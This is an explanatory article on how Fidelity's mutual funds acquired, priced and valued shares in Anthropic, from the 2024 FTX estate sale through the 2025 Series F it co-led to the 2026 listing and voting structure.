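# Fidelity's investments in Anthropic, including its co-lead of the 2025 Series F

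## Fidelity's first Anthropic shares, from the FTX sale to the Series E

Fidelity, one of the largest asset managers in the United States, has owned shares in the artificial intelligence company Anthropic since March 2024. Its mutual funds bought their first shares from the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. A year later they invested directly in Anthropic, and in September 2025 Fidelity co-led the company's $13 billion Series F.

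Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, is based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, founded it with several colleagues in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives its legal name as Anthropic, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The business was still young when Fidelity first invested. It had launched Claude in March 2023, and its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

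Fidelity Investments is a private company headquartered in Boston. In its annual report for 2024, Fidelity (2024) reported more than 77,000 employees and $5.9 trillion of discretionary assets, meaning money it invests on its own judgement. One part of the firm, Fidelity Management & Research Company, is the adviser that picks investments for the US mutual funds. In accounts of the Anthropic stake, "Fidelity" means this adviser and its funds, not the separate firm Fidelity International.

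A mutual fund pools the money of many savers, and a portfolio manager at the adviser decides what to buy with it. People who save through a Fidelity technology fund therefore own a small part of Anthropic without having chosen it, and they, rather than Fidelity itself, take the gain or loss. Most mutual fund money goes into listed companies, but Fidelity said in October 2024 that it had been investing in unlisted ones for more than 15 years and had made over 600 such investments (Fidelity, 2024).

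Private companies raise money in funding rounds, which are sales of new shares, usually at one price. Companies letter their rounds in order (Series A, Series B and so on). A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms and commits a large sum, and other investors then join. The valuation after a round is the round's share price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. It is called post-money because it includes the cash just raised.

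Investors in these rounds usually receive preferred stock, which ranks ahead of the common stock that founders and employees hold. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, draws on Anthropic's own certificates and shows the same basic rights for each series. If Anthropic were sold or liquidated, preferred holders could either take back the original price of their shares before common shareholders received anything, or convert each preferred share into one common share and take their portion of the proceeds. Converting would bring them more money if the proceeds were large enough, and the repayment right would limit their losses if they were not.

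### The FTX estate's sale

FTX owned Anthropic shares because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had backed the company early. Unchained reported that he bought about 8% of it in 2021 for $500 million, through a subsidiary now named Clifton Bay Investments. He used a form of SAFE, an agreement under which an investor pays at once and receives shares when the company next sets a share price. The investment became Series B preferred stock, which Forge lists at $11.23 a share.

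FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. New managers ran its estate, the pool of assets held for creditors, under court supervision. The estate included a valuable stake in Anthropic that it had no reason to keep long term. The managers asked the court for permission to sell the stake in stages, after Anthropic had finished its own fundraising. In December 2023, Anthropic had sought $750 million at a valuation of around $18 billion, which Blockworks estimated made FTX's stake worth about $1.4 billion. The court approved the sale procedures on 29 February 2024.

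The first sale followed three weeks later. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), dated 22 March, lists 24 purchasers for about 29.5 million Series B shares at $30.0045 each, a total of $884 million. Mubadala, an investment company of the Abu Dhabi government, took $500 million and the trading firm Jane Street $100 million. Fidelity's funds came third, with 1,499,775 shares. At the agreement's price, those shares cost $45.0 million, about 5% of the sale, though The Block reported $50 million.

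The sale was very different from a funding round. The buyers took the shares "as is" and accepted that the estate might have undisclosed information about Anthropic. Until the court gave its final approval, the estate could keep seeking higher bids and cut the allocations of lower bidders. None of the cash went to Anthropic, since the estate was raising it to repay FTX's customers. The buyers took FTX's place in Anthropic's existing investor agreements, including those on voting and the resale of shares.

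The signature pages list six Fidelity funds as separate purchasers. Three are US technology funds: Select Technology, Advisor Technology and VIP Technology (which investors hold through insurance products). The other three are Canadian.

*How Fidelity Built Its Anthropic Bet* (Welch, 2026), an article for the fund research firm Morningstar, also dates Fidelity's first purchase to March 2024 and names Select Technology as one of the first funds to hold the shares. Three large-growth strategies invested soon afterwards: Series Blue Chip Growth under Sonu Kalra, Growth Company under Steve Wymer, and Advisor Series Growth Opportunities under Kyle Weaver and Becky Baker. None of those funds signed the March agreement, so they must have acquired their shares in another transaction.

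### The Series D shares

Welch mentions only FTX as a source of the early shares, but the funds' own reports suggest there was another. Select Technology's report for the quarter to 31 May 2024 lists two nearly equal lots of Anthropic preferred stock (Fidelity Select Portfolios, 2024).

| Select Technology's holding | Series B | Series D |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition date | 22 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
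| Shares | 468,400 | 477,478 |
| Cost | $14,616,272 | $14,326,489 |
| Cost per share | $31.20 | $30.00 |
| Anthropic's original price for the series (Forge) | $11.23 | $30.00 |

The Series B lot came from FTX. The fund, share class and date all match the court papers, but the cost differs slightly. At the contract price, 468,400 shares come to $14,054,108, and the fund recorded 4% more than that, almost to the dollar. The round percentage looks like a charge added to the price, but the agreement rules out brokers' fees on the purchasers' side, and neither document explains the difference.

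The source of the Series D lot is less clear. Its acquisition date is the day the FTX estate told the court about its second and last sale of Anthropic shares. That sale raised $452.2 million, and the venture capital firm G Squared was the largest buyer, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024). Bitcoinist put the sale at about 15 million shares at $30 each, the same price Fidelity's funds paid for their Series D shares. The matching date and price suggest that Fidelity bought from FTX again.

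The share counts, however, indicate that FTX's whole stake was Series B stock. Its two sales add up to roughly 44.5 million shares, which at the Series B price of $11.23 come to $500 million, the amount Bankman-Fried paid in 2021. The estate's sale price of $30.0045 was also Anthropic's issue price for Series D stock. Forge's entry for March 2024, for instance, lists 4,999,250 shares raising $150 million, which works out to the same price. But the match proves little about which shares the estate held, since it in effect sold its Series B shares at the Series D price.

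So the Series D shares most likely came from Anthropic or an earlier Series D investor, but Select Technology's report doesn't name the seller. The Series D shares were a slightly better buy for the fund than Series B shares at the same price, because they carried a repayment right of $30 per share rather than $11.23, according to the terms Forge lists.

A smaller Fidelity fund also bought both classes, on the same two dates as Select Technology. Its report, which the filings site CapEdge reproduces, lists $2,450,784 spent on Series B in March and $2,391,239 on Series D at the end of May.

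Welch puts the combined early investment at approximately $30 million, which is hard to reconcile with these sums. Select Technology alone had spent $28.9 million by the end of May, and the smaller fund brings the total to $33.8 million. The March agreement alone committed Fidelity's funds to $45.0 million. The $30 million may cover only the three growth strategies, which Welch's wording allows. If the court sale closed on the agreed terms, the March commitment and the two known Series D purchases add up to at least about $61.7 million for 2024.

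The investment was small for funds of this size. Select Technology's two lots together made up about 0.2% of its $14.8 billion in net assets.

### The Series E

Fidelity next bought shares in an ordinary funding round. At the start of February 2025, Anthropic was in advanced talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI-backer Fidelity marked up its stake in Anthropic by 25%* (2025), a summary of a Business Insider story. On 3 March, Anthropic (2025) announced a larger round, a Series E of $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Anthropic named eight other investors, including Fidelity Management & Research Company.

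The new investors paid $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, which includes their money, so together they got about 5.7% of the company. This valued the existing business at $58 billion. A shareholder who owned 1% before the round and bought nothing in it would have owned about 0.94% afterwards. Anthropic did not disclose how much each investor put in, so Fidelity's share of the 5.7% is unknown.

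The 5.7% is also calculated as if everyone paid the full price, but Forge lists 51.5 million Series E shares at $56.09 and another 77.1 million at $20.93. The cheaper shares probably came from earlier financing that converted in this round, as FTX's SAFE had converted into Series B shares. If so, existing shareholders gave up more of the company than the announced cash alone would imply.

For the funds that had bought in 2024, the price per share mattered more than the valuation. According to Forge, Anthropic's valuation more than tripled in the year to March 2025, from $18.4 billion to $61.5 billion. The share price rose only 87%, from $30.00 to $56.09 ($3.00 to $5.61 after adjusting for the ten-for-one split in 2026). The valuation rose more because it also counts shares issued in the meantime, such as those Amazon received in November 2024, and earlier holders gain nothing from these.

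Many more of Fidelity's funds invested in Anthropic around the time of the Series E. Welch lists three that invested in February 2025 (Contrafund, Series Opportunistic Insights and Advisor New Insights) and others that followed in March, including Capital Appreciation, Trend, Equity Growth and OTC. The three February funds invested before the round was announced, so they either committed to it early or bought existing shares from another holder. Welch doesn't say which, or give the cost of any of the 2025 purchases. Fidelity's funds report what they paid for each restricted holding, as Select Technology did in 2024, but neither Fidelity nor Anthropic has published a total for the round.

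Welch calls Fidelity the only asset manager in the Series E, but whether that is true depends on how the term is defined. Of the other investors Anthropic named, Lightspeed, Bessemer Venture Partners, General Catalyst and Menlo Ventures are venture capital firms. Cisco Investments and Salesforce Ventures invest for their parent companies, and Jane Street trades with its own money. D1 Capital Partners is harder to classify because it invests outside clients' money in both listed and private shares. In the broad sense of the term, D1 and the venture capital firms are asset managers too.

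Fidelity is the only company on the list that sells mutual funds to the public. But the list is incomplete. Anthropic wrote that the named firms had invested "among other new and existing investors", so another fund company could have taken part without being named. Six months later, Forge's list for the Series F included two of Fidelity's largest fund rivals, BlackRock and T. Rowe Price.

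## The Series F of September 2025 and Fidelity's role as co-lead

Less than five months after the Series E, Anthropic was negotiating its next round. Investors had expected a valuation of about $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). By 25 July 2025, press reports put it at $150 billion. Four days later, the Financial Times reported $170 billion and said that ICONIQ Capital had proposed the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks $170 Billion Valuation in Iconiq-Led Funding Round*. ICONIQ is an investment firm that manages the wealth of technology founders such as Mark Zuckerberg.

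The amount Anthropic sought also grew. Muppidi reported for the technology news site The Information that Anthropic first wanted $3 billion but might take as much as $5 billion because investors were so keen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave the same range and said ICONIQ was in talks to invest about $1 billion. On 21 August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks to raise $10B in new funding* (2025) relayed another Bloomberg report that the target had doubled to $10 billion. It listed TPG, Lightspeed, Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures as expected participants, but not Fidelity.

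On 2 September, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. ICONIQ led the round, with Fidelity Management & Research Company and Lightspeed as co-leads. Anthropic raised more than four times what it had first sought, and nearly as much as in all its earlier rounds combined, which SiliconANGLE put at $14.3 billion.

The Series F valued Anthropic at $170 billion before the new money, the figure newspapers had reported in July. If that figure also excluded the new money, Anthropic met the extra demand by selling more shares at the proposed price rather than raising the price.

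Anthropic named 19 other significant investors, a more varied group than in March. They included fund managers (BlackRock, T. Rowe Price and Baillie Gifford), private equity firms (Blackstone, TPG and General Atlantic), hedge funds that also buy private shares (Coatue and D1), a pension fund (Ontario Teachers') and two sovereign wealth funds (GIC of Singapore and the Qatar Investment Authority). The Decoder reported that Dario Amodei had told employees in July that Anthropic would start taking money from the Middle East despite concerns about doing so. The Qatari fund confirmed its investment on the day of the announcement (QIA, 2025).

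### What the round did to existing shares

The new investors received about 7.1% of Anthropic for their $13 billion. If the company had raised $5 billion at the same $170 billion pre-money valuation, it would have sold about 2.9%, so the larger round diluted existing shareholders more than twice as much.

Existing shareholders who bought nothing in the round owned a smaller percentage of Anthropic afterward, but their stakes kept their value at the round's price. A 1% stake fell to 0.93%, while the new cash raised the company's valuation from $170 billion to $183 billion, so the stake was worth about $1.7 billion both before and after.

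Existing holders gained because the price was much higher than in March. The valuation was 2.98 times that of the Series E, a little short of the "more than tripling" in Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation*. The price per share rose less, from $56.09 to $140.97 ($5.61 to $14.10 after adjusting for the 2026 split), or about 2.5 times. Fidelity's funds had paid $30.00 for their Series D shares in May 2024, so the Series F price was 4.7 times what they had paid.

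As with the Series E, the two ratios differ because the number of shares increased. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives roughly 1.1 billion shares after the Series E and 1.3 billion after the Series F. The Series F accounts for about 92 million of the additional 200 million shares. Anthropic did not explain the rest in its announcement, but they may include stock for employees.

### Lead and co-lead

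"Lead" and "co-lead" have no fixed legal meaning. A lead negotiates the price and invests a large sum. It usually also examines the company's finances and sets out the main terms in a short document called a term sheet, so later investors don't have to negotiate from scratch. Some leads also ask for a board seat. A co-lead shares part of this work or commits enough money to earn the title. Large rounds often have several co-leads, since few investors want to put billions into one private company.

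ICONIQ did the work of a lead investor in the Series F. It proposed the terms, discussed investing about $1 billion, and one of its partners, Divesh Makan, supplied the only investor quotation in Anthropic's announcement. In late July, Temkin (2025) mentioned in *Anthropic reportedly nears $170B valuation with potential $5B round* that a second lead investor might join.

There is also some evidence of Lightspeed's role. The law firm Fenwick represented Lightspeed, while Orrick represented Anthropic. This suggests that Lightspeed at least reviewed the documents closely, though most large investors would do the same.

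The only public evidence of Fidelity's role is its title of co-lead and the purchases its funds reported. Neither Fidelity nor Anthropic has described what Fidelity negotiated, whether it influenced the price or how much it committed. ICONIQ had proposed terms valuing Anthropic at $170 billion by the end of July, so Fidelity may well have accepted a price that another firm had set. It could still have bargained over other terms, or helped make the larger round possible by committing early.

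Dates in Fidelity's fund reports offer some support for an early commitment. Fidelity's *Consolidated Quarterly Holdings Report* (2026) for the Growth Company K6 Fund, a version of Growth Company for workplace retirement plans, gives 18 August 2025 as the acquisition date of its Series F shares. That is 15 days before the announcement and three days before the press reported the $10 billion target. The fund records trades when it agrees to them, so it may have paid later. But the price was evidently settled by 18 August, because the fund's cost works out at the final $140.97 a share.

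The same report suggests how some Fidelity funds came to invest in February 2025, before Anthropic announced the Series E. It shows that the K6 fund acquired its Series E shares on 14 February at the round's price of $56.09. The other funds that invested that month therefore probably also committed early to the Series E, rather than buying from an existing shareholder.

### How much Fidelity bought

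No firm-wide total for Fidelity's Series F investment is public, but two of its funds give an idea of the scale. The K6 fund reported its costs directly. For Contrafund, a much larger fund with about $176 billion in net assets, Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2025) shows only market values on 30 October 2025. Those values divide exactly into whole numbers of shares at $140.97 each, which gives the share counts and, assuming Contrafund paid the price of each round, the costs.

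| | Contrafund (calculated) | Growth Company K6 (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Series E shares | 204,700 | 14,200 |
| Series E cost | about $11.5 million | $796,428 |
| Series F shares | 602,500 | 19,800 |
| Series F cost | about $84.9 million | $2,791,158 |

Contrafund put about seven times as much into the Series F as into the Series E, and the K6 fund put in three and a half times as much. Both positions were still tiny. Contrafund's Series F shares made up 0.048% of its assets.

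Together the two funds spent about $87.7 million, or 0.7% of the $13 billion. That is a minimum and a poor guide to Fidelity's total, since 50 Fidelity funds held Anthropic shares by the autumn of 2026, according to Welch.

Fidelity's later stake also provides an estimated maximum for its Series F investment. Welch puts the whole stake at roughly $5 billion in November 2026, which appears to be its value at the time and not the amount invested. By then Anthropic had sold Series H shares at $589.01 each, the pre-split price listed by Forge, and Fidelity was valuing the company above its Series H valuation. At $589.01, a $5 billion stake would be about 8.5 million shares. If all of them had come from the Series F, they would have cost about $1.2 billion.

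Some of the shares came from other rounds, so the funds probably bought less than that in the Series F, which would be less than about 9% of the round. The estimate would be too low if the funds had since sold many shares, or if Fidelity also bought for clients outside the 50 funds. Unless either is true, Fidelity could have invested anything from a modest amount to about the $1 billion ICONIQ had discussed.

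### The case for the price

Anthropic justified the valuation by pointing to its growth. Its run-rate revenue had risen from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. Claude Code, its programming tool, had reached run-rate revenue of over $500 million within months of its full launch in May. Anthropic said it would use the money to expand capacity for business customers, deepen its safety research and support its growth abroad.

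The price was still open to question, because the $183 billion valuation was about 37 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue. OpenAI was bringing in about $12 billion a year at the time, by Muppidi's account, and had raised money in March at a $300 billion valuation, or 25 times that revenue. Anthropic's investors were therefore paying about 50% more per dollar of revenue, which made sense only if they expected Anthropic to grow faster or earn better margins. Anthropic's announcement gave no figures for costs or profits, so outsiders could not use it to judge the company's margins.

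Run-rate revenue also needs care because customers who joined last month may leave before the year is out, and a run rate can easily be mistaken for a year's actual sales. In the copy of its press release on GIC's website, Anthropic described Claude Code's $500 million as "yearly revenue", although the product had been fully available for only a few months. The version on Anthropic's site has "run-rate revenue" instead. The GIC copy also has "the fastest-growing technology company in history" where Anthropic's site has "one of the fastest-growing".

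On the other hand, the Series F was cheaper than the Series E relative to sales. The March valuation of $61.5 billion was about 61 times the revenue run rate at the start of the year, though the multiple was presumably somewhat lower by March because revenue had grown. Revenue grew about fivefold between January and August, while the valuation only tripled between the two rounds. An investor who had accepted the March price had reason to find the September price easier to accept, provided the growth continued.

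### The 2026 rounds

Anthropic raised money twice more before its stock market listing. The Series G in February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion, just over twice the Series F figure. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced a Series H of $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud computing companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon.

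Run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier in May. The Series H valued Anthropic at about 21 times its run rate, well below the 37 times of the Series F, even though its valuation had risen more than fivefold. Those who doubted the 2025 price would have been right only if revenue growth had slowed sharply, which it did not do over those nine months.

The price of Series F investors' shares had risen from $140.97 to $589.01 ($14.10 to $58.90 after adjusting for the split), or to about 4.2 times what they paid. At the new price, their $13 billion investment was worth about $54 billion on paper. If they had bought no more shares, their combined stake in the company would have fallen from 7.1% to about 5.6%.

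Anthropic listed Fidelity and its former co-lead Lightspeed as significant investors in the Series H, but Fidelity was neither a lead nor a co-lead. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and the six co-leads included ICONIQ and Capital Group, another large mutual fund manager. No amounts were disclosed for Fidelity or Lightspeed, so the change of title does not show that they invested less than in 2025. The Series H was five times the size of the Series F, and co-leading it may have required a much larger investment.

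Welch writes that Fidelity took part in every round after March 2025. Anthropic named Fidelity in its announcements of the Series F and Series H, which supports this for those two rounds. The statement applies to the firm as a whole, not to each fund. On 28 February 2026, the Growth Company K6 Fund still reported only Series D, E and F shares, so any Series G shares Fidelity had bought by then were in other funds.

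## How Fidelity's funds hold and value the shares

Fifty Fidelity funds owned roughly $5 billion of Anthropic shares by autumn 2026. This counts each version of a strategy separately, so Growth Company and its K6 retirement version are two of the 50. In October, *Which Funds Have the Largest Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI* (Welch, 2026) ranked Fidelity second among mutual fund firms, behind Capital Group with $10 billion. The ranking may understate T. Rowe Price, which does not report its individual private holdings to Morningstar.

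The $5 billion in the October article is the value of the shares on the funds' own marks, which are the funds' estimates of a holding's value when no market price exists. We can infer this because Welch wrote in November that the stake had "grown to roughly $5 billion" from small beginnings, and because fund portfolios list holdings at their current value. The article describes the $5 billion as money "invested", but the funds paid far less. Nobody has published the total they paid.

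Fidelity's listing of Contrafund's portfolio on 9 July 2026 shows Series E, F and H shares worth $488.3 million. At the price of each round, they had cost about $109 million, including $12.8 million for 21,800 Series H shares. If the whole $5 billion stake had the same ratio of value to cost, Fidelity's funds would have paid about $1.1 billion for it. This estimate is rough, because funds that bought in 2024 had much larger gains, and any that bought mainly in the Series H had much smaller ones.

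Only seven of the 50 funds had more than 1% of their assets in Anthropic. Select Technology had the most, at 3.2% in August 2026, followed by Trend, OTC and Growth Discovery at around 1% each. Chris Lin manages OTC and co-manages Growth Discovery, which helps explain why both funds are near the top. Contrafund's $488 million stake was only 0.27% of its assets in July.

Much of the value of Select Technology's large position comes from the rising share price. CapEdge's *Select Technology Portfolio* shows the fund's two original lots at 0.2% of assets in a portfolio that appears to date from late November 2024, about the same percentage as when the fund bought them. If the fund kept all 945,878 of those shares, they were worth $557 million at the Series H price, or 19 times their cost. That would have been 3.3% of the fund's late-2024 assets of about $17 billion.

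### The rules for private shares in a mutual fund

Investors can withdraw from a US mutual fund on any business day at a price based on the value of its holdings that afternoon, and the fund must pay them within seven days. Before the listing, Anthropic's shares fit this arrangement poorly because they did not trade on an exchange and contracts restricted their resale.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US funds, limits illiquid investments to 15% of a fund's net assets. An investment is illiquid if the fund does not expect to be able to sell it within seven days without significantly moving its price. A fund whose illiquid holdings rise above 15% may not buy more, but it doesn't have to sell at once. It must notify the SEC within one business day, and its board must receive a plan for getting back under the limit.

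All of a fund's illiquid holdings count towards the limit. In February 2026, the Growth Company K6 Fund had 6.0% of its assets in restricted securities, which are investments not registered for public sale. Anthropic accounted for 0.16 percentage points of that. Withdrawals can also push a fund towards the limit, because it usually sells listed shares to pay departing investors. If a fund with 3.2% of its assets in Anthropic lost half its assets this way, the same shares would make up 6.4% of what remained.

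The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires funds to value their holdings at market prices where these are readily available, and otherwise to estimate fair value in good faith. A fund's board has this duty, but the SEC lets it assign the work to the adviser. Fidelity's fund boards have done so, and a Fair Value Committee at the adviser sets the values. This creates a conflict of interest, because the adviser earns fees based on the fund's assets, so higher valuations increase its fees. To address this, the SEC's rule bars portfolio managers from determining the values of their own holdings and requires the adviser to report to the board.

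Outsiders see the funds' valuations of their Anthropic shares only after a delay. Funds file their full portfolios with the SEC, which publishes one month of each quarter 60 days after the quarter ends. Many funds also publish their holdings themselves about 30 days after the end of a month or quarter, according to another Morningstar article, *Why Seeking Anthropic Exposure Via a Fund or ETF Probably Isn't Worth It* (Shannon, 2026). On 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Welch could give Select Technology's weighting only as of August.

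### How Fidelity arrived at its marks

Fidelity's fund reports describe several ways to value a private company. The committee can look at the price of recent investments in the same or a similar security, or at the financial measures of comparable companies. It can also estimate future cash flows and discount them for risk, or value the company's assets and liabilities. The reports don't disclose how the committee weighed these methods for Anthropic. Shannon writes that many fund managers start from the price of the latest funding round and adjust it for market conditions or large private trades.

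Fidelity's valuations of its Anthropic shares fit that description. The 2024 figures come from Best of AI's summary of press reporting, and the CapEdge portfolio supports the November figure. The later prices are calculated from the share counts, costs and values in Fidelity's reports, except the last, which is an estimate.

| Date | Price before the split | Split-adjusted price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
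| August 2024 | $30.00 | $3.00 | Fidelity's mark |
| November 2024 | $37.44 | $3.74 | Fidelity's mark |
| February 2025 | $56.09 | $5.61 | Price paid in the Series E |
| October 2025 | $140.97 | $14.10 | Mark, equal to the Series F price |
| February 2026 | $259.14 | $25.91 | Mark, probably the Series G price |
| July 2026 | $589.01 | $58.90 | Mark, equal to the Series H price |
| Autumn 2026 | about $824 | about $82 | Estimate from the implied valuation |

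The first mark matched what the funds had paid for their Series D shares. The 25% increase by November 2024 came between lettered rounds, so the committee must have relied on other evidence. The higher mark still proved conservative, as Fidelity's funds paid 50% above it in the Series E three months later.

When a new round set a higher price, Fidelity raised the value of its older shares to match. In October 2025, Fidelity valued Contrafund's Series E shares at $140.97 each, the same as its Series F shares, although the Series F carried a larger repayment right. That right was worth little by then, because at a valuation of $183 billion, holders of either series could expect to receive much more by converting their shares to common stock.

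The Series G price is inferred from the K6 fund's report. GIC (2026) announced the round, which it led with Coatue, on 12 February 2026. Sixteen days later, the K6 fund valued its Series E and F shares at $259.14. Dividing the round's $380 billion valuation by that price gives about 1.47 billion shares, a plausible increase from 1.3 billion after the Series F.

The same report values the fund's Series D shares at $273.72 each, 5.6% more than the others, without giving a reason. The repayment right can't explain the difference, because the Series D has the smallest of the three.

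### The estimate of $82

The last mark in the table is estimated from Anthropic's total valuation. Welch reported in November that Fidelity had valued the company at roughly $1.35 trillion in its latest disclosure. The Series H had valued it at $965 billion, or $58.90 a share, so scaling up in proportion gives about $82 a share, assuming the number of shares had not changed since May.

That assumption can be badly wrong. Best of AI reported that Anthropic's shares were trading privately at $51.44 in February 2025, which supposedly implied a valuation of $33.2 billion. Dividing that valuation by the price gives about 645 million shares, but the Series E figures a month later imply 1.1 billion. Using the later count, the private price valued Anthropic at about $56 billion.

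The risk is smaller for the $82 estimate. Welch links to Shannon's comparison for the $1.35 trillion valuation, and that comparison also converts share prices into valuations by scaling from the Series H. Reversing the calculation should therefore recover the share price Fidelity reported, even if the true number of shares had changed. The $1.35 trillion is less certain. The share count probably hadn't changed much anyway. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX*, gave an expected listing price of $70 to $78 a share and a valuation of $1.3 trillion. That implies 16.7 billion shares if the valuation refers to the top of the range, or about 17.6 billion if it refers to the middle, compared with 16.4 billion at the Series H.

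The $82 may also be higher than Fidelity's mark for most of its shares, because Shannon's comparison used the higher figure where a firm valued different series differently. If Fidelity still valued its Series D shares 5.6% above the rest, the $82 would apply only to those, and Fidelity would have marked most of its shares at about $78.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its November listing, so Fidelity's estimate was close on either reading. But the committee now had some guidance from press reports about the valuation Anthropic might seek. Those reports varied widely. Welch's October article gave an expected valuation of $2 trillion, Shannon gave $1.5 trillion on 4 November, and Forlini reported the $1.3 trillion six days later.

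### Other firms' marks and what they mean for savers

Fund firms valued the same company very differently. Shannon found split-adjusted marks ranging from $58.90 at Franklin Templeton on 30 September to $91.65, about 55% higher, at T. Rowe Price on 30 October. Fidelity's mark was $82.

Differing dates explain at most a fifth of the spread in marks. Among portfolios dated 30 September, the marks still ran from $58.90 at ClearBridge, which Franklin Templeton owns, to $85.10 at the Tema Electrification ETF (exchange-traded fund), a gap of $26.20 compared with $32.75 for the full range. The rest comes from judgement. Franklin Templeton and ClearBridge appear to have kept the Series H price unchanged for four months, while other firms had raised theirs.

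ClearBridge's mark was 29% below the $83 listing price, and T. Rowe Price's was 10% above it. The listing price is an imperfect standard for judging the marks, because a company and its banks often set it below what they think investors would pay. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that the first trade on 19 November was at $111.50, well above every mark in the comparison.

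When a fund misvalues its shares in a company, some of its savers gain at the expense of others. Suppose a fund has 3.2% of its assets in Anthropic, valued at $58.90 a share, when the shares are worth $83. The holding should be worth 41% more, so the fund's price is about 1.3% too low. Someone who invests $10,000 that day receives fund shares worth about $10,130, and the $130 comes from the savers already in the fund. Someone who withdraws $10,000 gives up about $130 to those who stay. If the valuation is too high, new savers overpay and those who leave gain.

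For a position the size of Contrafund's, the same error would be worth about $11 on a $10,000 investment. It would also be hard to exploit. Shannon thought ClearBridge's low mark might leave its fund more room to gain from the listing, but buyers in November knew only the September mark, and Franklin Templeton could have raised that mark after Anthropic filed its prospectus in October.

The listing removed most of this discretion. In the K6 fund's report, Fidelity values shares of newly listed companies at the full market price even during a lock-up, when existing holders may not sell. If it treats Anthropic the same way, its funds' prices now follow the stock each day. The first trade was 34% above the listing price. That gain would have added 1.1% to the value of a fund with a 3.2% position in Anthropic, and a saver who had left the fund the day before would have missed it.

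### The debate over private shares in mutual funds

One argument for letting mutual funds buy private shares is that most savers cannot buy them directly. US rules reserve most private share sales for institutions and wealthy individuals, who generally need an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million excluding their home. Anthropic's share price rose about 28-fold, from $3.00 in August 2024 to $83 at the listing, before most savers could invest directly. Index funds, which Revell describes as a route to Anthropic for people with workplace retirement plans, could buy only after the company listed. A mutual fund that invested earlier gave its savers some of the gain and spread their risk across many other companies.

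Anthropic is a flattering example because it did so well. The K6 fund's report for February 2026 shows a wider range of results. Its convertible preferred shares, nearly all in private companies, had cost $418.7 million and were worth $934.2 million, or 2.2 times as much. Shares in the rocket company SpaceX accounted for 71% of the gain, and the rest were worth 1.4 times their cost. Some had lost almost all their value. Series D shares in Rad Power Bikes had cost $2.1 million and were worth $2, and a $2.9 million investment in AgBiome was worth $5,118.

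The fund's common stocks, almost all of them listed, were also worth about 2.2 times their cost. This comparison gives no sign that the private shares as a group had done much better than the listed ones, but it is rough, because the fund had held its investments for different lengths of time and the report leaves out those it had already sold.

Shannon objects that the positions are too small to make much difference to a saver. If a 3.2% position rises by half, it adds 1.6% to the fund, or $160 on a $10,000 investment. The same rise in a 0.27% position, like Contrafund's in July, adds about $14. An ordinary day's movement in the fund's larger holdings can easily outweigh any gain in Anthropic.

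Small positions also weaken the objection that marks are discretionary, since an error in valuing a 0.27% holding barely changes the fund's price. The two objections can't both apply fully to the same fund, because a position large enough for a valuation error to matter is also large enough to enrich savers.

Private positions can become a large part of a fund. The Tema Photonics & Optical ETF had more than 9% of its assets in Anthropic, according to Welch's October article. A 41% error in valuing a 9% position would change the fund's value by 3.7%. Contrafund's SpaceX holding grew from about 1.8% of its assets in October 2025 to 6.2% in July 2026. Stakes that large let savers benefit meaningfully from a company's success, but they also make the adviser's valuation much more important.

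Shannon was writing for people who might buy a fund in November 2026 to profit from the listing, and the objections are strong for them. Most funds had already raised their valuations close to the expected price, and a new investor would have to buy the whole portfolio to get a small amount of Anthropic. Investors who had been in Select Technology since 2024 were in a different position, because if the fund kept its original shares, those shares had gained about $528 million by the Series H, or roughly 3% of the fund's late-2024 assets.

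## Voting power, the OpenAI stake and the 2026 stock market listing

Fidelity's shares give it a claim on Anthropic's value but very few votes. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, describes five classes of common stock. Fidelity owns neither of the two classes whose holders choose the board, which carry no right to profits.

| Class | Holders | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
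| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

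Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, to help balance profit against its public purpose. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in the general vote. The founders alone hold a majority of that vote, so they can fill those three seats whatever the other shareholders want.

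The founders could lose control if enough of them leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as giving power to the Trust in that case, so ordinary shareholders would still not control the board.

### Fidelity's share of the vote

Fidelity's preferred shares almost certainly became Class A shares at the listing, because Class N is mainly for business partners. The funds gained an ordinary vote and lost their right to be repaid before common shareholders.

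The funds' stake is worth $5 billion and Fidelity values Anthropic at $1.35 trillion, so the funds own roughly 0.37% of the company. Class A shareholders as a group have 49.9% of the general vote, so the funds would have roughly 0.18% of it if every share voted.

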